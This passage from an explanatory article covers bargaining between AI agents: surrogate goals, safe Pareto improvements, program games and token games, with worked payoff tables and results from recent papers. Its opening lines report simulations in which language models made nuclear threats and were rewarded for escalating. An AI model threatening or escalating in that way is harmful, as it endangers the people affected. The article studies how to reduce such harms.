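These results do not show how often threats would fail elsewhere. The 25% is hard to interpret without knowing how often opponents de-escalate when nobody has threatened them. The scenarios also discouraged compliance. In one, the models read that backing down would make allies defect, and in another, that whoever struck first would probably survive. Under the rules, threats of all-out nuclear strikes had only a limited effect on territory until someone had used a nuclear weapon, which rewarded models for going beyond threats. Agents with less to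 lose by conceding might concede more often.

### Giving threats a harmless target

An agent's owner can try to make failed threats less harmful by giving the agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal meant to make threateners target something the owner doesn't care about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a blog post in 2017.

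In Alice's case, it works as follows:

1. Bob lets an AI agent decide how to respond to threats. He instructs it to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending $100 on advertisements against him.
2. Alice can now threaten to burn $100 instead. She would lose the same amount by carrying out this threat, and the agent is just as likely to give in to it.
3. If the agent gives in, Bob leaves the market, as he would have done before. If it refuses, Alice burns her money and Bob's business is unharmed.

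Suppose the agent gives in 60% of the time. The table shows Alice's payoff first, in dollars.

| Alice's threat | Agent gives in | Agent refuses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run advertisements | 200, −300 | −100, −500 | 80, −380 |
| Burn money | 200, −300 | −100, 0 | 80, −180 |

Alice does equally well with either threat, and Bob does better by $200 on average if she threatens to burn money. However often the agent gives in, Alice's two averages are equal and Bob saves $500 each time the agent refuses. Bob therefore does not need to work out how strong Alice's position is, as he would to pay her to leave him alone. Unlike a policy of never giving in, the surrogate goal also does not make Alice worse off, so she has no reason to resist it.

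Bob still loses his market to extortion 60% of the time. The surrogate goal protects him only when a threat fails.

Since Alice is indifferent between the two threats, she might still choose the advertisements. Bob could make his agent slightly less likely to give in to that threat. If the agent gave in 58% of the time, threatening to run advertisements would be worth $74 to Alice, while threatening to burn money would still be worth $80. But if she overlooked the surrogate goal, the agent would refuse more often than Bob originally wanted. Alternatively, the agent could treat burning $90 as equally bad as $100 of advertisements. The threat to burn money would then be worth $84 to Alice, so both she and Bob would gain.

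This works only if Alice believes that the agent cares about burned money. She has good reason to doubt it, because Bob doesn't care. Once she threatens to burn her money, he would like the agent to refuse, since he loses nothing if it refuses and $300 if it gives in. If Alice thinks the agent will give in only 30% of the time, the threat is worth −$10 to her, and she goes back to the advertisements. Bob therefore has to bind himself not to overrule the agent, in a way that Alice can verify. When he decides how tough the agent will be, he also has to act as if failed threats still hurt him, or he will be tempted to make it tougher.

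### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can adopt a surrogate goal. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In a second version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. A model with the surrogate goal should give in to the second threat as often as the original model gave in to the first. The researchers estimated these rates from 20 responses per scenario.

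The simplest of the four methods compared was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one. The second was fine-tuning (further training) on examples in which the model responded to a threat to burn money as it would to the ordinary threat.

The third method used three separate prompts. The first asked the model whether the scenario contained a threat to burn money, the second asked it to translate any such threat into an ordinary one, and the third asked it to respond to the translation. Because the prompts were separate, the model that responded never saw that the real threat was harmless. The fourth method was the same, except that the researchers trained a model specifically to translate.

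They also tested 1,216 situations that involved burning money but no threat. An agent with a surrogate goal should not, for example, start campaigning against artists who burn banknotes.

| Method | Match between responses to the two threats | Change in behaviour without a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, with written reasoning | Much worse than the others | Just over 5% |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9% |
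| Three separate prompts | Close second | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |

Fine-tuning and the three-step method also left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged, and had little or no effect on tests of general ability. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus perform much worse on some of these tests, mostly because the model refused more questions, but did not affect GPT-4's scores. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method overall because it had the fewest side effects.

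The paper appeared in April 2026, but the models it tested (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus) date from 2023 and early 2024. Newer models may follow a simple prompt much better. They may also refuse less often to translate threats. GPT-3.5 refused so often that the three-step method gave results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

A bigger limitation is that no model played Alice, so it remains unknown whether an agent making threats would notice the surrogate goal, believe in it and change its threat. The models on Bob's side could also only give in or refuse. If Bob's agent could respond to negative advertisements with positive ones, it would be unclear what the equivalent response to burning money should be.

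### Renegotiating after a clash

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a concept Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced in 2022. A safe Pareto improvement changes how players play a game so that none ends up worse off, however the original game would have gone. Clifton describes a simple case in which two countries let a simulator they both trust decide the outcome of a war instead of fighting it. If the simulator awards a disputed territory to each country with the probability that the country would have won the war, both keep the same chance of getting the territory and avoid the damage of fighting.

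Programs that can read one another's code can do something similar. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) illustrates this with two AI assistants arranging a meeting. Their owners meet only if both assistants choose the same slot.

| Slot both choose | Owner 1's payoff | Owner 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
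| Slot 3 | 1 | 1 |

If each assistant insists on its owner's favourite slot, there is no meeting and both owners get 0. To avoid this, each assistant can submit a program that first works out the result of both assistants' default strategies. If the defaults would clash and both programs name the same better outcome, such as slot 3, they choose that instead. Otherwise they keep to their defaults. An owner can therefore still insist on the best slot, because the fallback applies only when insisting would fail.

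DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each player is always willing to use some program of this kind, as long as the player is certain that others won't punish it for doing so. This assumption excludes an opponent that sees willingness to renegotiate as weakness and demands more because of it.

The programs still have to name the same outcome. DiGiovanni and colleagues make agreement easier by letting each program list a set of outcomes it would accept, and this set can depend on the other program. A fixed rule then picks an outcome that is on both lists. Under similar assumptions, each player gets at least the lowest payoff it would receive in any efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody can gain without someone else losing. This minimum is 1 for each owner in the scheduling game. It is −1 for each driver in the first game of chicken, so two drivers who had both committed to driving on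 would no longer get −10.

But making a clash less harmful can also encourage recklessness. If a clash in chicken left each driver with −1, driving on would never be worse than swerving. It would bring 1 instead of 0 against a driver who swerves, and both choices would bring −1 against one who drives on. Both drivers might then always drive on and get −1 each, although they could have had 0 each if both swerved.

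### Improving the outcomes without changing the incentives

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) avoids this problem by keeping the players' incentives the same. It starts from a version of chicken in which B has a third option, conceding, which gives A 8 and B 0. B would never concede, because swerving is always better for B. But conceding produces the largest total payoff, which the players can share if they can make binding payments.

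Each driver writes "drive on" or "swerve" on a piece of paper instead of playing directly. Both have already committed to a rule that determines their actions and payments based on the two notes. Sauerberg and Oesterheld introduced this method, which they call a token game, in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025).

| Notes | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
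| Both write "drive on" | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| A writes "drive on", B "swerve" | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| A writes "swerve", B "drive on" | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both write "swerve" | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

In the second row, for example, B concedes and A pays B 3, which leaves A with 5 and B with 3. Every payoff in the token game is half the original one plus 2.5, so the drivers have the same reasons for choosing each option and should make the same choices. No outcome is worse for either driver than the corresponding outcome in the original game, so they don't need to agree on how that game would have gone.

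By contrast, the drivers might never agree to toss a coin over who swerves. The toss would give each of them 3 on average, but a driver who expects the other to swerve expects 5 from the original game, and both may expect the other to swerve, or claim to.

The token game does not completely remove the danger. If both drivers write "drive on", a random draw makes them crash five times in twelve and swerve otherwise, which gives the average payoff of −2. If the rule always prevented the crash, both drivers would have more reason to write "drive on".

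The drivers can replace the crash with a payment to an outsider. Suppose B cannot concede, and the drivers commit to swerving whatever the notes contain. If both write "drive on", they pay an outside investor 24 in total, which leaves each with −9, as in the original game. After any other notes, they pay each other whatever is needed to reproduce the original payoffs. They sell the investor the right to the 24 in advance. An investor who thinks each driver writes "drive on" one time in six would pay up to 24/36, or about 0.67, which the drivers share and keep whatever happens.

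To see how often such improvements exist, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 350,000 random two-player games with three to nine actions per player. Giving delegates different goals, as in the 2022 paper, could improve 6.4% of the games. Token games alone could improve 9.0%, and token games with payments could improve 46.3%. In 71% of the games that token games with payments could improve, only one player could gain, and the other lost nothing.

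Real conflicts do not have random payoffs, so these percentages are more useful for comparing methods than for predicting how often agents could use them. The figure for payments also assumes that players can transfer any amount without loss, which an agent with a small budget cannot do.

When several improvements are possible, the players may disagree about which one to adopt. With token games and payments, this happened in about 8% of all the random games. Each player could then try to commit first to the improvement it prefers, which would start another commitment race. If those commitments clashed, the players would end up playing the original game.
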